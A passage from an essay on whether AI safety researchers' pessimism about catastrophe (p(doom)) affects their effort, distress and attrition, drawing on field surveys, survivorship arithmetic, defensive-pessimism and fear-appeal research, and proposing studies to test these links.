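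The theories also don't settle who suffers most. In helplessness theory, Ruth should be the least distressed because she has some control, but control can also bring guilt. Rodriguez told Greenberg on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she drove herself hard partly because she felt she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Greenberg replied that someone who didn't feel able to make a difference might feel "off the hook". On this account, Ruth lies awake over the hours she didn't work, while Samuel can go home at five without guilt.

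In the survey, 56% of respondents reported guilt and 29% reported feeling hopeless or depressed. This suggests that more people are burdened by feeling responsible than by feeling powerless, at least among people who answer such surveys. But the respondents worked on many problems besides AI, and nobody has published how many of those who felt guilty also thought their work mattered.

### Why p(doom) should predict little about effort

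Pessimism about the field may still be correlated with effort, because people who think the field will fail may be more likely to think their own work is useless. Suppose half of the pessimists in a field think their work matters, compared with 70% of the optimists. People who think their work matters average 50 hours a week, and the rest average 40. The pessimists then average 45 hours and the optimists 47. If hours also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between hours and optimism is only about 0.09, while the correlation between hours and thinking one's work matters is about 0.44.

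A survey would need about 970 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller correlation, and about 40 to have the same chance of detecting the larger one. One estimate put the full-time staff of all AI safety organizations at 1,100 in 2025. A modest survey could therefore test whether people who think their work matters work harder, but it probably couldn't show whether p(doom) is related to effort.

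The surveys described earlier don't make this comparison. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports answers from 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, includes estimates of the risk but no question about how hard anyone worked. It does show what respondents wanted others to work on. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later clearly leaned towards putting in fewer.

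People who expected AI sooner also tended to think catastrophe more likely (r = −0.25 between the expected date and the risk). These results are weak evidence that the gloomier attendees wanted to do more about the problem. But with 59 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero, and attendees who recommended that the field do more may not have done more themselves.

Pessimism might also change what people work on. When attendees could name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. One attendee wanted much more work on slowing or pausing AI, conceding that this would be difficult but calling the alternatives fragile. This resembles how the campaigners looked for new methods after a defeat. But the attendees' choices may have nothing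 to do with defeat, since they could think technical research is valuable but already has enough resources.

There is some indirect evidence that people prefer work whose effects they can see. The alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues were most enthusiastic about testing what AI systems can do and about interpretability, the study of how the systems work inside. Berg and colleagues suspect this is because researchers feel they can make direct and measurable progress in these areas. If so, believing that their work matters may steer people towards problems where progress is easy to measure, whether or not those problems are the most important. But Berg's company, AE Studio, favours neglected approaches, so it had a reason to judge the popular ones unfavourably. Berg and colleagues also didn't ask the researchers why they preferred these areas.

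Some respondents also worried that the field had no objective way of measuring the impact of research. That would make it hard for Ruth to confirm her view of her work or for Samuel to correct his, so both may keep the beliefs they started with.

Even a strong correlation between effort and the belief that one's work matters wouldn't prove that the belief causes the effort. The effort could instead cause the belief, since someone who has spent five years on a method has reason to think it useful. High stakes could also explain several of the findings. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, the forum post that treated Clearer Thinking's figures as a warning about the field, argued that people make big career changes and work hard because they think AI safety is an exceptional opportunity to help, and that the same belief makes them anxious. If that is true, the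 most anxious people may also be the hardest workers, although the anxiety itself doesn't increase their output.

Fear can distort p(doom) too. In Witte's model, someone who sees no remedy may calm herself by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. She would then report a low p(doom) and do little work, so a survey would link optimism with low effort. Another person might report a high p(doom) because everyone she admires does. So even an accurate correlation between p(doom) and effort would be hard to interpret.

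### Who has already left

People who become discouraged may leave the field before anyone surveys them. If 100 pessimists and 100 optimists enter the field, and 60 of the pessimists and 20 of the optimists leave within a few years, a survey of those who remain would cover only 40 pessimists and 80 optimists.

| | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the field | 100 | 100 |
| Left | 60 | 20 |
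| Still there | 40 | 80 |
| Average weekly hours of those still there | 45 | 45 |
| Total weekly hours from the original group | 1,800 | 3,600 |

Pessimism tripled the rate at which people left the field and halved the amount of work pessimists did as a group. A surveyor who contacts only the 120 people still in the field may miss this, because the remaining pessimists and optimists work equally long hours. Those who remain are also more hopeful overall than the people who entered, since only a third of them are pessimists.

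The survey could even suggest that pessimists work more than optimists when the reverse was true before people left. Suppose that everyone who later left had been working 30 hours a week, while the remaining pessimists work 50 and the remaining optimists 45. Before anyone left, pessimists averaged 38 hours and optimists 42. A survey of those who remain would show pessimists working five hours more than optimists. Pessimists who stay have usually found some reason to keep going, so they are a poor guide to how pessimism affects people in general.

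Inviting former workers, as Clearer Thinking did, only helps if enough of them reply. If 60 of 100 pessimists and 20 of 100 optimists had left the field, and half of those who stayed replied but only a tenth of those who left, the survey would include 6 departed and 20 remaining pessimists, and 2 departed and 40 remaining optimists. The rate of leaving would then appear to be 23% for pessimists and 5% for optimists, instead of 60% and 20%.

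High retention doesn't rule out a large effect either. According to a commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, about 80% of former participants in the MATS training programme are still in AI safety. If half of all the participants were pessimists, 30% of the pessimists and 10% of the optimists could have left, again a threefold difference. But at most 40% of the pessimists could have left, even if no optimists did.

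Some people also leave the field for reasons unrelated to how likely they think success is. MATS partly attributes unemployment among its former fellows to a gap between the number of researchers and the number of safety jobs. A pessimist with a permanent post might therefore stay longer than an optimist who can't find a job. To learn whether pessimism drives people out, a surveyor would have to ask people about it before they left and record whether they had been offered work.

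Others may stay because they would lose too much by leaving. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a forum essay, describes people who dropped out of university or moved across the country to join the field. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they can easily end up working, living and spending weekends with other people in AI safety. If Samuel lives like this, he might lose his flat and most of his friends by resigning. He could stay for years after deciding that his work is useless, and a study that measured only persistence would count him as a success.

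### A forecast with no exam date

Ruth's dread of the future of AI is less like Maya's dread of her talk than it first appears. Defensive pessimists usually do well, so they look like the most encouraging precedent for people who expect to fail, but that precedent may apply less to Ruth.

Maya's gloomy forecast contradicts her record of nine good talks out of ten, but the field has no comparable record to check Ruth's 10% against, because nobody has yet built a system much more capable than people. An optimist might appeal to a broader record. Greenberg pointed out to Rodriguez that people had good reason to fear a Nazi victory in the 1940s and nuclear war in the early 1960s, and humanity got through both. But people can look back on such a record only if they survived, and Ruth may think AI is a different sort of danger. If she has weighed the arguments and sincerely believes her estimate,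 she is closer to the realistic pessimists whom Norem and Cantor left out of their experiments.

Maya can also relax once her talk is over, but Ruth has no date after which she can relax. One of Clearer Thinking's respondents said that because the need is unlimited, the feeling of having done enough today "almost never arrives". Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez about a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which people keep checking the news and can't slow down. Nobody has shown that defensive pessimism works when the anxiety never ends.

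Ruth may never learn much from the result. If AI goes badly enough, she won't be alive to learn from it. If it goes well, a colleague who had said 90% would seem more accurate, but Ruth still won't know whether 10% was too low, because things with a 10% chance happen fairly often and this one can't be repeated. She also has much less control over the result than Maya, whose own work mostly determines whether her talk goes well. Ruth's project adds 0.04 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, which depends on companies, governments and thousands of other people.

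The comparison works much better for Ruth's own papers. Suppose she has published six and is convinced that reviewers will reject the seventh, due in three weeks. She imagines a reviewer showing that her striking result comes from a bug, that her test questions were in the AI model's training data, or that a simpler method would have done just as well. So she asks a colleague to rewrite the key code from scratch, writes new test questions and runs the simpler method. In this case she has a good record, a deadline and a decision a few months later, and she can act on each of her worries.

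One person can be both kinds of pessimist. Ruth may sincerely expect the field to fail and defensively expect her paper to fail, and only the second expectation resembles what Norem studied. The first may also weaken the second. Defensive pessimists need to care a great deal about succeeding, and if Ruth thinks the field is doomed, she may not care enough about the paper to worry about it properly.

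Groups can similarly imagine larger failures and identify work to do in response. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, attendees wrote memos proposing plans for a crisis, exercises to rehearse life after human-level AI, and ways to make society more resilient. One respondent wanted to prepare for a good response to a serious accident short of catastrophe. No one has tested whether imagining failures this way improves a group's work, and it could make relaxed members anxious, as imagining mishaps seems to do to strategic optimists.

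### Worries that end in a task

Experiments on defensive pessimism and on fear appeals both suggest that imagining a bad outcome is more useful when it leads to something a person can do. In AI safety, people who respond to a fear with a specific test, meeting or piece of writing should get more done than equally frightened people who keep dwelling on it.

Greenberg told Rodriguez about a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe without the checking. Greenberg thinks people who follow every piece of AI news may be doing much the same. Rodriguez replied that flying is safe and AI may not be, but that reading about every new model doesn't make anyone safer either. Checking the news feels like preparation because it takes effort and concerns the right subject, but it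 usually gives a person nothing to fix.

Some of Clearer Thinking's respondents felt relief once they started work, which fits the prediction, but the published results don't show whether particular worries had led them to particular tasks. The best evidence still comes from studies of students throwing darts and solving word puzzles.

People may not need to feel hopeful before they act. Greenberg described behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed people do things they used to enjoy even though they expect to get little from them. They write down how much they expect to enjoy each activity and then how much they did, and usually find they were too pessimistic. He called it one of the most effective treatments for depression. If the same applied to Viktor, starting a small project might help him more than an argument about the odds. But a research project may not become enjoyable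 as quickly as an outing with friends.

The same research suggests that if Ruth's preparation depends on imagining mishaps, a supervisor who tells her the paper will be fine may take away her reason to check the code. But the evidence that encouragement does harm is weaker than the evidence that preventing people from thinking through mishaps does. It is therefore safer to predict that reassurance will do harm if it leads Ruth to check less, and may otherwise do none.

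Reassuring Ruth about the whole field is different, because she doesn't use her estimate to make herself prepare. The reassurance might just not persuade her. Greenberg said that therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear, but that this doesn't help people who have already studied the evidence on AI and found it frightening. He preferred to ask how much fear a person would choose to feel if she could set it with a dial. Rodriguez said that her fear and guilt seemed proportionate and seemed to keep her working, but that she would turn them well down, though not to zero.

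Berg and colleagues ended their article by telling alignment researchers that their colleagues were more hopeful about making progress than they thought, and encouraging them to keep working with that in mind. The research suggests this news could have two opposite effects. Learning that others haven't given up may make a lonely researcher feel that she belongs to a group worth joining. But volunteers and protesters did less when they learned that more of their colleagues planned to turn up, and a researcher who hears that things are going better than expected might also ease off. Berg and colleagues could have tested this by sending the good news to a random half of their respondents and asking everyone a month later what they had worked on.

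### Alarming newcomers

People who have just heard about the danger don't yet have a project, so a frightening message may leave them in Viktor's position, not knowing what would help or whether they could do it. Witte's model predicts that many of them will avoid the subject. But the large reviews of fear appeals did not find that they reliably backfire, so alarm without a usable action is more likely to fail to recruit people than to drive them away.

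Newcomers can become more alarmed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares also asked how confident people were and how high a global priority the problem should be, but not whether they intended to do anything about it.

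The question was about what would happen if AI development continued *unimpeded*. The estimate is therefore more like a smoker's risk of illness if she keeps smoking than like Ruth's p(doom), which accounts for whatever people will do. An attendee whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% could leave feeling that a campaign to stop development was more worthwhile than before, or that nobody would stop it. Both reactions fit the published numbers, but they should have opposite effects on what she does next.

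*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a design that could be adapted to test this. Field randomly gave 111 AI experts one of four passages to read. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements on questions such as whether catastrophic risks are overstated. None of the statements concerned the experts' own plans. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and about 9% of respondents worked in AI safety, so the survey is also weak evidence about people already in the field.

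What newcomers can do depends on where they live and what their skills are. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* thought that people outside the main centres of AI safety could start or help a local group. Otherwise, the commenter suggested calling their representatives in Congress every month or two, deleting Twitter and trying not to think about the subject too much. In Witte's terms, calling Congress is a way to control the danger, and deleting Twitter is a way to control the fear. The model treats these as rival responses, but someone with only one small thing to do may be quite sensible to do it and then think about something else.

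People who want a career in the field face a harder problem. Attendees at the Summit broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent, not money. Yet according to the same forum discussion, MATS recently accepted only 4% to 7% of applicants. Its co-director has said that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers. Organizations told MATS that they mostly hire senior people who need little supervision. A newcomer may therefore hear that the field urgently needs people, apply, and be turned down.

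Bandura expected early failures to do the most harm to self-efficacy. When about 95% of applicants are rejected, a rejection is weak evidence about any one of them, but a newcomer who doesn't know the acceptance rate may conclude that she isn't good enough, an internal explanation for a result with a largely external cause. If this happens often, alarm could drive away people who were willing and able to help. Whether it does is unknown, because surveys of the field don't include people who gave up at that point.

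### Tests that researchers could run now

Some of these predictions can be tested without a new survey, because Berg and colleagues published their anonymized data, including how long respondents had been involved in alignment and whether they thought the field was on track. If pessimists leave at a higher rate, they should make up a smaller share of long-serving respondents than of recent arrivals. The test is rough, since experience might make people gloomier and the two groups entered the field at different times, but a large gap in either direction would still be worth knowing about.

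Other data may be private. In the discussion of *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organizer of the Alignment Jams research events offered to privately share two surveys, one on p(doom) and one on the difficulties AI safety researchers face. The surveys would be much more useful if the same people answered both and someone could match their answers.

An experiment could separate the effects of low mood on AI safety researchers' work from the effects of expecting failure. Rethink Wellbeing has had more than 150 people in its group therapy programme, and its operations lead says that participants may gain four to eight productive hours a week. The organization could randomly assign half of its next AI safety participants to wait 12 weeks, and ask everyone at the start and end about their hours, their p(doom) and whether they thought their work mattered. If the treated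 group worked more but its p(doom) hadn't changed, distress must have been limiting their work independently of their p(doom). If they also came to think their work mattered more, it would be harder to tell whether that belief or the reduced distress had helped.

A proper study of Ruth and her colleagues would take longer, because it would have to ask a few hundred new entrants the same questions every six months, even after they left. The questions would need to cover each person's own project as well as the fate of the field, and supervisors or records of finished work could be used to check what people said about their effort. The study could then show whether the same person worked more or less after bad news raised her p(doom), and whether it mattered that she still had something useful to do.
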